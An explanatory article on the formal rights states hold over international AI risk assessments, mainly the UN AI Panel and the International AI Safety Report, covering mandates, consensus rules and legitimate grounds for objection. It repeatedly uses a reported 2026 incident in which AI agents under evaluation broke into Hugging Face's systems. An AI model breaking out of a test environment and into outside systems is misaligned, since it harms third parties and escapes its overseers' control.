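# Objection and Consent Rights of States in International Scientific Bodies That Assess AI Risk

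## What are objection and consent rights in a scientific advisory body?

Objection and consent rights are formal powers that a state holds over the work of an international scientific body. An objection is a state's formal request that the body change, postpone, narrow or not publish a piece of work. A consent right is stronger, because the work cannot go ahead until the state agrees. States may also have weaker rights, such as advance notice of a publication, or a veto, which lets a single state stop the work permanently. International expert groups now publish assessments of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and the states whose companies, data or policies appear in them have both good and bad reasons to want influence over them.

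A scientific assessment body reviews evidence and reports to governments without making binding decisions. An early example is the scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which the UN General Assembly set up in 1955. The committee evaluates exposures and health effects but sets no limits. Regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings when they write standards. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this separation of assessment from regulation with keeping trust in the committee amid geopolitical tension. A state that objects to an assessment is therefore objecting to a text that binds no one, though regulators, investors and rival governments may act on it.

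How much a state can do about a study depends on where the evidence comes from. A study here means any single product of an assessment body, from a full report to a short brief or a test of an AI system. Most assessment bodies collect published research, weigh it and write up what it supports. They need no permission to do this, so a state that dislikes the result can only try to change the text. Testing an AI system requires access to it, which the company that owns the system, or the government with authority over that company, can refuse. Inspectors have to enter a laboratory or data centre, and foreign inspectors ordinarily need the agreement of the state where it is located.

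Both of the main AI bodies synthesise existing research. The UN General Assembly created one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN Panel). In the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states gave the Panel 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and asked for one summary report a year, with thematic briefs where the Panel thinks them necessary. The Panel released a Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

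The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments called for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN Panel, leads the report. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the second edition.

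### The six stages of a study

A study passes through six stages: mandate, scoping, access to evidence, drafting, approval and publication. The first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can serve as an example. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's press release launching the brief on 21 September, Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. A state, perhaps the home country of one of the companies, might want a say at every stage of such a study.

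The mandate is the founding text that sets what the body may study. States usually negotiate it, so a state can bargain for an exclusion without needing a special right. The 2025 resolution excludes military AI from the UN Panel's mandate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore left autonomous weapons out of its Preliminary Report, along with malicious uses of chemistry and biology so far as they concern the military domain. Such exclusions are easy to overlook because they prevent a study from starting, so no state has to object to it.

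The next stage is scoping, when the body picks a subject and frames its questions. Governments help to do this at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, as Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the case of the breach, our state could ask for notice of a planned study. It could also ask the body to narrow the question, for example by covering the security lapses but not the training methods that shaped the agents, or to drop the subject.

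The authors then need evidence. Public accounts may cover much of an incident like this one, but companies hold the server logs and internal investigations. A state could refuse to release them, or attach conditions such as confidential handling or a chance to check any passage that draws on them. A refusal matters less if the authors can use other evidence, but if the only copy of the logs lies within one state's jurisdiction, its refusal ends that part of the study regardless of the body's rules.

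During drafting, the state could ask to see the text, correct errors and receive written answers. Reviewers outside government often have this opportunity too. OpenAI and Hugging Face were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose writers decided for themselves which comments to accept.

Approval is the stage at which someone accepts the text as finished, and bodies differ most in who does this. At the IPCC, government delegates agree on the summary line by line. The UN Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. A state that takes part in approval can demand new wording, have its disagreement recorded or refuse to join the decision, while other states can only send their objections in writing.

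Even if a study is going to be published, a state could ask the body to redact a specific passage or detail, publish the state's response alongside the study, or delay publication. A short delay can matter a great deal because the UN Panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the date of the next meeting as 3–4 May 2027. If a state won a two-month delay in April, the report would miss that meeting, even though the full text would come out in June.

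### Eight rights, from notice to veto

Nearly everything on that list of requests corresponds to one of eight rights. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Right | What the state can insist on | What the body can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The body tells it of a planned study or coming publication beforehand | Carry on as planned |
| Comment | It may send remarks on a plan or draft | Ignore the remarks |
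| Right of reply | The body answers its comments, or prints its response with the study | Keep its own text unchanged |
| Dissent note | A footnote or annex records its disagreement | Keep the text, with the disagreement on view |
| Time-limited delay | The body holds the study back for a fixed period | Publish once the period ends |
| Consent with presumed agreement | The study waits for its answer, but silence after a deadline counts as yes | Go ahead if no answer comes in time |
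| Consent without presumed agreement | The study waits until it says yes, however long that takes | Revise the plan and ask again |
| Veto | It stops the study or text for good | Nothing, short of changing the rules |

The biggest step is from a dissent note to a delay, because a delay lets the state control whether readers can see the study yet. A reply or dissent note only adds to the record, and readers can judge it for themselves. Replies and dissent notes are easy to confuse. A reply is the state's own text, and in principle any outsider to the body could be allowed one, whereas a dissent note is part of the study and normally records the view of someone who took part in adopting it.

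The ranking is based on formal powers, and the order can differ in practice. Three months' notice gives a state no control over a text, but it does give the state time to lobby the authors, withhold data or prepare a rebuttal. A delay matters more when the subject changes quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a finding in its Preliminary Report that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, a study of AI agents delayed by a year would come out roughly two to three doublings late. A year's delay would do less damage to an IPCC assessment, since a full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years.

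A consent requirement with no deadline is slightly weaker than a veto because, after a state refuses, the body can offer better safeguards and ask again. If the state never agrees, the effect is the same. A power that permanently stops a study but is not called a veto is a de facto veto. A delay that can be renewed indefinitely can work as one, and so can a refusal to share the only evidence.

### Consensus, voting and silence

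The rule a group of states uses to make decisions can also create de facto vetoes. Under majority voting, a proposal passes if enough members vote for it, and the smallest number that can prevent this is the blocking minority. The IPCC has 195 member governments. If all of them voted on a text, 98 would have to oppose it to stop it under a simple majority rule, and 66 under a two-thirds rule. Outvoted states keep some influence over detail. Under United Nations committee rules, for example, delegates vote first on the amendment that differs most from the text, and they can vote on parts of a proposal separately, so a state could lose the vote on the whole proposal but still win on a paragraph.

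Consensus means that a group takes a decision without a vote because no participant formally objects. It requires less than a unanimous vote, in which every member must vote yes, because a government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass. But a single formal objection can block the decision.

The conference that negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, for example, had to adopt it by consensus, and on 28 March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts that some delegations argued that acceptance by the overwhelming majority amounted to consensus anyway. They did not prevail, and the treaty was not adopted there. A few days later the General Assembly, which can vote, adopted it by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three states could block the treaty in the conference but not outside it. If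 a scientific summary stalls, it can be adopted by another route only if the body's rules provide one.

Scientists use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, even if a few people dissent. The UN Panel, for example, described its Preliminary Report as "a broad consensus among its members" and did not expect each of them to endorse every point. When consensus is a decision-making procedure, a single formal objection is enough to prevent it.

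A silence procedure lets a body reach consensus by correspondence. Someone circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft stands if nobody objects in time. When the COVID-19 pandemic kept delegates from meeting, the UN General Assembly's *Decision 74/544* (2020) allowed the Assembly's president to circulate draft decisions this way for at least 72 hours. According to the instructions to delegations (UN General Assembly, 2020), a member state only had to email a letter or a *note verbale*, a formal diplomatic note, to object. The president would then inform everyone that the silence had been broken.

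In June 2020, the silence was broken on a draft about how the General Assembly might vote without meeting. Muhammad-Bande (2020), the Assembly's president at the time, announced this in one sentence that named neither an objector nor a reason. Guidance from the UN Secretariat, which Muhammad-Bande (2020) had sent to member states that April, allowed any of them to request a vote during or after the silence period, so a draft could still go to a vote after an objection.

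Presumed consent applies the same rule to a single state, which is taken to have agreed if it does not reply by a deadline. The body then does not have to wait for a government that has no strong view or has mislaid the request. A government determined to refuse can still do so just before the deadline.

### A real secret or an unwelcome finding

In the breach example, the home state of one of the companies might ask for a paragraph to be removed because it describes a weakness that attackers could still exploit. If that is true, publication could harm people with no part in the dispute. But the paragraph may also embarrass a company that the government wants to promote, or a regulator that missed the problem, and the state could send the same letter to avoid that embarrassment. To tell the two apart, someone has to examine the detail and judge whether it would help an attacker, yet the state's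 argument is that outsiders must not see it.

A government's claim of secrecy may be harder to check in AI than in other fields. According to the UN Panel, most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, the United States holds an estimated 75% and China an estimated 15%. If either government objected on grounds of secrecy, the state best equipped to check the claim would be its main rival, whose judgment the objector would be unlikely to accept.

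A dangerous detail published by mistake cannot be recalled, whereas a finding that a state wrongly suppresses can still come out later. By then, however, governments may have made the decisions it should have informed. This delay is a serious problem in AI, where the UN Panel already warns that evidence may arrive too late to act on.

Oweke describes a dilemma between credibility and legitimacy, because heavy government involvement can compromise the science, while complete isolation can make it irrelevant to policymakers. States split along these lines when they negotiated the UN Panel. A bloc of developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could offer guidance on administration and governance, and countries of the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke used to represent the developing countries' bloc, so this account comes from one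 side of the negotiation. Neither position settles what to do with the disputed paragraph. Strong rights would let a state that is only embarrassed use the same arguments as one that is threatened. Without any rights, a state with a real secret would have nowhere to take its case, but it could still protect itself by withholding the evidence in the first place.

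## What can a state do today if it objects to an international AI risk study?

A state that objects to a study by the UN Panel can write to the Panel, criticise it in the General Assembly and vote against its members when they next come up for appointment. It cannot make the Panel wait, reply or change the study. The International AI Safety Report gives states slightly more influence, at least under the rules its organisers wrote in 2024. Those rules let experts nominated by governments comment on drafts and have a remaining disagreement printed. In both cases the authors decide what the text contains.

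### What resolution 79/325 leaves out

Governments have no right to see drafts of the UN Panel's reports, no comment period and no procedure for lodging an objection. The UN General Assembly created the Panel by a resolution adopted on 26 August 2025. That resolution did not set up a plenary, the standing assembly of member governments that runs the IPCC and IPBES and decides their rules, including those on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. The General Assembly is the nearest equivalent, but the resolution does not call for it to approve the Panel's reports.

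Governments left these things out partly because they could not agree on them. Besides the guidance dispute described earlier, developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on fuller operating principles and adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. The Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs then had to work out the rules of procedure without guidance from governments.

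The developing countries did not get the guidance channel they wanted. The states that wanted to keep governments separate from the scientists got only general wording that members serve in a personal capacity and must commit to scientific independence. No rule stops a government from lobbying members.

### The channels that remain

A government can influence who sits on the Panel. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 names, giving "due consideration to nominations from Member States", and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States, China and Germany each have two.

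Having a national on the Panel does not give a state a seat there. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel had confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could see its documents. If members follow these rules, a government will not see a draft, even through its own national.

States can also address the co-chairs directly, because the resolution asks the co-chairs to brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and "hear views". The first briefing was on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the Preliminary Report came out. The automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), shows about 35 delegations speaking and no US speaker. Each state had three minutes, or five if it spoke for a group, before its microphone was turned off, and the Algerian delegate was cut off partway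 through a question.

States could voice their views at the meeting but do little else. China hoped for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations, and a bloc of developing countries asked whether the report would contain any. Bengio answered that the Panel did not make recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it. South Korea asked the Panel to share the report before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Governments received it at the same time as everyone else, on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened, which gave them enough time to prepare a speech about the report but hardly enough to check its evidence.

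The third channel is the Global Dialogue, where a state can dispute the annual report's findings in front of other governments, companies and researchers. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will also consult governments in search of "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. A state that cannot change a finding in the report may therefore still keep it out of what governments jointly conclude. That could matter more to the state than the report's wording, since governments act on what they have agreed.

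The Dialogue can also add to the Panel's work. In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI committed to taking the Dialogue's outcomes into account and said it was ready to accept new tasks from member states. It did not offer to drop a task at a state's request.

States that fund the Panel could also try to influence it by threatening to stop contributing, but states that have never contributed don't have this option. The Panel gets its support staff from existing UN resources and otherwise relies on voluntary contributions, which the final resolution requires to be public. The Preliminary Report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund, as donors. At the June meeting, Bengio asked for more contributions because he considered the members' meeting in Madrid that April vital to finishing the report.

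Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the Panel for naming its donors without giving the amounts or conditions, but add that this is not evidence of capture. Without the figures, an outsider cannot tell how much leverage any one donor would gain by threatening to withdraw funding.

The last channel is the Panel's renewal. Under paragraph 12, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement in which states first decided to create the Panel. The review falls in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. States could use it to end the Panel, narrow its mandate or add the procedures they left out in 2025. The resolution sets no expiry date, and it is unclear what would happen if the Assembly made no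 decision. States can propose a new resolution at any time, but the review gives them a scheduled occasion to do so.

All of these channels are slow. Suppose a government disliked the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, published on 21 September 2026. It could complain at the Assembly's next briefing, whenever that was held, and again at the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The review would begin that autumn at the earliest, and the current members' terms run until February 2029, more than two years after the brief appeared. These channels could affect what the Panel writes next, but they could not hold back or correct a brief that the government learned of on the day it was published.

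### The February 2026 vote

States have forced a formal decision through only one of these channels, the appointment of members. India's delegate later said the 2025 resolution had passed by consensus, but when the 40 names came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

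The US objected to the Panel's existence before the Panel had written anything. The US delegate stated a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it, together with the Global Dialogue, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the US view, the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition.

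Taken literally, the complaint is mistaken, because the Panel cannot regulate anything and its reports may not prescribe policy. But the reports feed into a Dialogue whose co-chairs will look for common understandings among governments, so a state that opposes international rules on AI has some reason to object at the start of that process. Its objection is to what governments might do with the science, and a right to comment on a draft or print a reply would not have resolved it.

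Ukraine's objection was much narrower. Its delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. The delegate cited a possible conflict of interest and the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one name without opposing the other 39, and it abstained. Mexico's delegate praised the balance of the membership and regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the entire list.

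An alleged conflict of interest is a specific complaint that someone could investigate. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests when nominated and throughout their service, but it does not name anyone to judge a challenge. Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations from individual members in July. Ukraine had no declaration to check and no committee to complain to. Tucker and colleagues point to two other models: the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database, and a standing committee at the IPCC reviews confidential disclosures.

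The United States voted against the Panel, but this did not affect the Panel's membership, which includes two Americans. Seven months after the vote, the Panel published a study of a security failure at OpenAI, an American company.

### How the exclusion of military AI hardened

States had their greatest influence over the Panel when they negotiated its mandate. Over successive drafts, they tightened the exclusion of military AI, while their formal role in nominating experts disappeared and then returned.

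| Text | Military AI | Briefings to the Assembly | Nominations by states | Future of the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 2 | Recalls only that the Global Digital Compact covers the non-military domain | One a year | "Due consideration", alongside other nominations | The Assembly must review it |
| Draft 3 | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and does not touch military development or use | Up to two a year | "Due consideration", alongside other nominations | The Assembly may decide on its continuation |
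| Draft 4 | The exclusion covers the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue as well as the resolution | Up to two a year | No mention | The Assembly may decide on its continuation |
| Final text | Same as draft 4 | Up to two a year | "Due consideration" restored | The Assembly may decide on its continuation |

Draft 2 only recalled the scope of an earlier agreement, which left the Panel considerable freedom to decide what was relevant. Draft 3 made civilian AI the focus of the resolution itself, which still left scientists free to mention a military use if the evidence led there. Draft 4 removed that freedom by restricting the Panel's activities to civilian AI, and the UN General Assembly kept this wording almost word for word.

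The restriction appears in the preamble, in a phrase beginning "bearing in mind". Preambles usually give context, while operative paragraphs contain the instructions. Paragraph 1, which asks the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, does not repeat the exclusion. The Panel could have argued that the preamble was only background, but in the July report it treated the restriction as an explicit limit on its work. As a result, malicious uses of chemistry and biology in the military domain fell outside its mandate.

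The report still lists malicious use of chemistry and biology by non-state actors among the questions on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but the size of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. The Panel's remit therefore depends on who misuses the technology, and it covers a terrorist group's attempt to make a pathogen but not a defence ministry's weapons programme.

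Some evidence is relevant to both military and civilian risks. A test of whether an AI system helps a novice carry out laboratory work produces the same result whoever employs the novice, so the Panel can still use it. The military exclusion limits the Panel more when the subject is a state's own conduct, such as a government using AI in a secret weapons programme. Cyberattacks are also hard to classify because criminals and armies use the same tools. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the Panel would avoid strictly military applications but would cover security problems involving criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors.

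No outside body decides where the military domain begins, so a government that wanted to keep the Panel away from a subject could call it military and object at the next briefing. Russia insisted in June that the report should cover only non-military uses, and India called for "strict adherence" to the mandate that states had agreed. Bengio replied to India that the Panel completely agreed. A state's strongest argument today is probably an appeal to the mandate, because the Panel already accepts that the mandate binds it, whereas it can note a complaint about methods or tone and carry on.

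Later studies may test the limits of the Panel's mandate. According to the September press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the brief on the Hugging Face breach suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. In the UN, collective security usually means joint action by states against threats to peace. The breach involved a company's test and a civilian target, so the brief stayed within the mandate on any ordinary reading. If a later study went further in treating AI safety as a security matter, a government that wanted a narrower Panel could cite it in support.

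### Who controls the Panel's text

The Preliminary Report carries a disclaimer that the Panel "exercised full discretion over the inclusion of the content of this report". The Panel alone takes responsibility for the content and its publication, so an objecting government would have to persuade the members. How it might do that depends on how they write.

For the Preliminary Report, members divided into seven working groups by subject. Each group could read the others' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole Panel met weekly, and an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. At the Madrid meeting, members asked what would happen if one of them disagreed with a conclusion so strongly that it held up the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the complete text at the end and give a go or no-go. If a member refused, the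 report would still be published, with the disagreement stated at the end. Bengio said that "no one can actually veto what the majority of the panel members think".

Panel members thus have something close to a right to a dissent note, which states lack. No member used it for the Preliminary Report. The experts may have agreed, or they may have already removed the points they disagreed on. Ressa's account partly supports the second explanation. She told the Assembly that agreement among 40 scientists pulls a text toward the centre, that contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, and that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

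A government with a sympathetic expert on the Panel could benefit without making a formal objection. The expert need only question a finding until colleagues soften it, and readers would not know that the finding had been disputed. There is no evidence that this happened, and Ressa described the safeguards against interference in some detail, but outsiders have little means of checking. Tucker and colleagues criticise the report for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" when its task included documenting disagreement. Ressa had told the Assembly that any member could register an inability to support a passage and that the dissent would stay visible. In the published report, the only general sign of dissent is the statement that no member need endorse every point.

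Published working methods would help settle the matter, and the United Kingdom has asked for them at least twice. In February 2026 its delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. In June the UK asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how people outside the Panel had taken part in drafting. The co-chairs described their process at length, but neither committed to publishing it. Tucker and colleagues examined the July report and the documents on the Panel's organisation and found no explanation of how members decide on content when they disagree. They wanted the Panel to state what threshold counts as consensus and how it handles minority views.

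The lack of published rules weakens an objecting state's position. If the IPCC skips a review stage, a government can cite the rule that requires it. A government that believes the UN Panel handled evidence badly has no written standard to cite, so even a valid complaint is likely to look like political dislike of the findings.

The procedure behind the Panel's first thematic brief was even less visible. The Panel released it as an "advance unedited version" during the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when heads of government gather in New York. The Panel's press release describes the support staff as having no control over the science and lists no outside reviewers. Oweke had already noted that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, because they respond to events within weeks.

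A brief on a specific incident contains claims that a company or its home government might want to check. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported some of these claims: around 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and their activity reached an OpenAI research cluster and Hugging Face. On the day of publication, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged outside experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further. Any state that disputed a figure could also send a correction. The Panel could include it in an edited version or leave the text unchanged, and no rule required it to give a reason.

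### What the International AI Safety Report allows

The International AI Safety Report has a written procedure for disagreements, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the first report. The Chair, Bengio, has the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. There is also an Expert Advisory Panel of people nominated by the countries that attended the Bletchley summit, plus one nominee from the United Nations.

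This panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared and gives feedback on drafts. The secretariat, the report's administrative staff, collates the comments and coordinates the edits. If nominees disagree about the content, the Chair and the secretariat try to reach a consensus among them, and if they can't, the Chair decides. The nominees then receive a near-final version, and any nominee who still disagrees may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

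Suppose a nominee thought the report overstated how much AI systems help people make biological weapons. The nominee could send contrary studies and argue the case at a meeting. If Bengio remained unconvinced, the sentence would stay, and the nominee could ask for a note beside it but could not hold up publication. A participating government can therefore see the text in advance, comment on it and ask for a dissent note, all through its nominee.

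The chance to comment on a Safety Report draft is more than any government has at the UN Panel, but far fewer governments have it. Under the 2024 rules, only countries that took part in the Bletchley summit could nominate an expert, although the organisers were to reconsider membership after each summit. All 193 UN member states can put questions to the UN Panel's co-chairs. A small country outside the summit group could speak for three minutes in New York but could not comment on a Safety Report draft, even one that discussed its own AI policy.

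The rules also call for an open and publicly known process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". A government could use this clause to keep classified material it had supplied out of public view. It would be harder to use the clause to delete a finding that the writers drew from published research, because the clause concerns how openly the process runs and the Chair still controls the wording.

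These procedures, by their own terms, cover only the two versions of the first report, and they call for review before any later report. They are good evidence of what governments accepted in 2024, but a state could not simply cite them as the source of a right in a dispute over a later edition. The 2026 edition kept a similar division of work between nominated experts and writers.

The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, but the report still came out, in the same month as the US vote against the members of the UN Panel. Nothing in the 2024 rules requires governments to sign or approve the text, so a refusal withdraws political support but does not change the content. The reasons the United States gave for opposing the UN Panel do not explain this decision well, because the Safety Report is not a UN product and so UN overreach cannot be the complaint.

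A government with a scientific disagreement would have told readers more by writing a dissent note. They could have seen which finding it disputed and compared its reasons with the evidence. A refusal to back the whole report doesn't show readers what the government disputes or why. The government might reject one chapter, object to international assessment in general, or not have read the text.

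## Which reasons for objecting to a study are legitimate?

If a state gives its reasons for objecting, others can judge them. Some reasons are legitimate, because publication can expose a secret, help an attacker or spread a mistake. Others only protect the state from an accurate finding. Even a legitimate reason rarely justifies stopping a whole study, since a smaller remedy usually prevents the harm. The table lists seven common reasons, each with the mildest remedy that would be enough.

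| Reason | AI example | Harm that publication could do | Mildest sufficient remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | A brief on AI-run cyberattacks describes how an intelligence service detected one | Attackers learn to avoid detection | Redact the method |
| Trade secrets | A test of an AI system lists the exact mix of data behind it | Competitors copy the mix, and companies share less with testers | Redact the figures or give rough ranges |
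| Details that help attackers | A brief on a breach describes a flaw that nobody has fixed | Other attackers use the flaw | Wait briefly for the fix, or redact if no fix is possible |
| Factual error | A report overstates how many AI agents took part in an incident | Governments act on a wrong figure | Correct it, or print a reply if the authors disagree |
| Study outside the mandate | A civilian panel assesses a state's autonomous weapons | States that agreed to a limited body stop trusting it | Remove the part outside the mandate |
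| Lack of capacity to review | A country with few AI specialists gets two weeks to check a chapter about it | Errors about that country survive | Extend the deadline briefly, or print a later reply |
| Reputation or markets | A study finds that a national company's AI system fails safety tests | The company's shares fall and its government loses face | None if the finding is accurate, beyond a printed reply |

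### Secrets and attack methods

California lawmakers have already decided which reasons justify withholding information about AI. Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, requires companies to publish safety documents. They may redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey other laws, so embarrassment alone is not a valid reason. They have to describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the original text for five years. A state that objects to a study wants to edit someone else's document rather than its own, so it should need at least as good a reason.

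A dispute over an aircraft factory tested how much control a state should have even over its own documents. In 2000 the European Commission gave a favourable opinion on enlarging the factory, which stood beside a protected part of the Elbe estuary in Germany. An animal welfare group later asked the Commission for Germany's correspondence about the project, and Germany objected. EU rules let a member state ask the Commission not to release such documents without its "prior agreement", and the Commission treated Germany's objection as binding.

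The European Court of Justice rejected that reading in *Kingdom of Sweden v. Commission of the European Communities and Others* (2007). The state's agreement was necessary, but the state could withhold it only on grounds listed in the rules, and it had to give reasons based on those grounds. If it gave none, and the Commission also found that no listed ground applied, the Commission had to release the documents. EU members therefore have no unconditional veto even over the release of their own letters, and a state has a weaker claim to one over a study by independent scientists. The EU's list is looser than California's, however. It includes international relations and a state's economic policy, and a government could stretch either to cover embarrassing information.

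Companies can usually defend their own trade secrets, and an outsider can sometimes check their claims. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, voluntarily showed a risk report to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, including five passages that it kept out of the public version. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But Anthropic had marked four of them as intellectual property, and one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. The reviewers also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself.

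Information about training data helps evaluators work out which dangerous capabilities a model may have learned, but disclosing it raises security and intellectual property risks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). One option in the paper is for a company to disclose only the proportions of different datasets. An assessment body could similarly publish rough proportions in a public study and leave out the full list of datasets.

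Details that help attackers are a stronger reason to object than trade secrets, because the victims may live in any country. The right remedy depends on whether the weakness can be fixed. If a brief describes an unfixed software flaw, delaying it for a few weeks lets companies fix the flaw before the full brief is published. Delay doesn't help much with elicitation methods, the techniques that testers use to draw dangerous abilities out of an AI model. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, and a published method may work on them indefinitely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that competitors share an interest in some research on dangerous capabilities, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

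*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) covers what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, should share with similar institutes abroad. It sorts the information by risk. Evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident are safe to share. Detailed evaluation methods are a grey area, because a leak could help someone misuse a model. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies should not be shared by default, though less detailed versions might be.

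Attackers as well as allies can read a public study, so an assessment body should be at least as careful with these details. Thurnherr also counts the loss of a British or American technological lead as a harm. That concern is sensible for a national institute, but a body that reports to all governments has much less reason to protect one country's lead.

Ordinary readers may lose little if a study leaves out sensitive details. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a risk-modelling workshop where participants supported sharing the main insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested that a risk model's structure, meaning how one event could lead to another, is often more useful than its exact numbers, which may also be more sensitive.

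### Errors, mandates and missing experts

Factual error is the easiest reason to accept, since authors should want to know about their mistakes. They may still dismiss an objection because of who makes it. The IPCC had reported that Himalayan glaciers were likely to disappear by 2035. In 2009 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, released a study by the glaciologist V. K. Raina which suggested that the glaciers might not be melting as fast as many feared. Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”* recounts that Ramesh called the IPCC "alarmist" and that the IPCC's head, Rajendra Pachauri, called the Indian report "voodoo science".

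The IPCC's 2035 date was wrong. According to Carbon Brief, the mistake came to light about two months after Raina's study appeared. The Deccan Herald (2010) reported that the InterAcademy Council, which the IPCC had asked to review its procedures, blamed a failure to check the existing literature and take account of experts' review comments. The error did not prove Raina right about everything, but the IPCC could have corrected the date without giving India any power over the rest of the report, and it would have avoided a long scandal.

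The same episode shows why some states struggle to check a text. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the IPCC drew on about 2,500 scientific reviewers, while India had barely more than a dozen glaciologists. Scientists had worked on roughly 50 of the more than 9,000 Himalayan glaciers. A similar gap is likely in AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Evidence from elsewhere may therefore not fit these countries well, though low use does not prove a lack of experts.

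A country short of experts could reasonably ask for a few more weeks and some technical help, but it should not get an open-ended delay. Training specialists takes years, so if every study had to wait for them, the country with the fewest would in effect have a veto.

Unlike the other objections, a mandate objection can be legitimate even if the disputed finding is accurate. States agreed to a body with limits, and they may withdraw support if it exceeds them. Anyone can check such an objection against the founding text, without access to secrets. The obvious example is military AI, which is excluded from the UN Panel's work. A topic outside a body's current focus may still be within its mandate, however. The 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on emerging risks. If a later edition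 returned to copyright, a state could not fairly object that the subject was outside the mandate.

A state that thinks a study falls outside the body's mandate should object at the scoping stage, when the body can still change course easily. A state that first raises this objection after seeing an unwelcome conclusion deserves some suspicion, unless no rule entitled it to earlier notice, as with the UN Panel's September brief.

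### Reputation and markets

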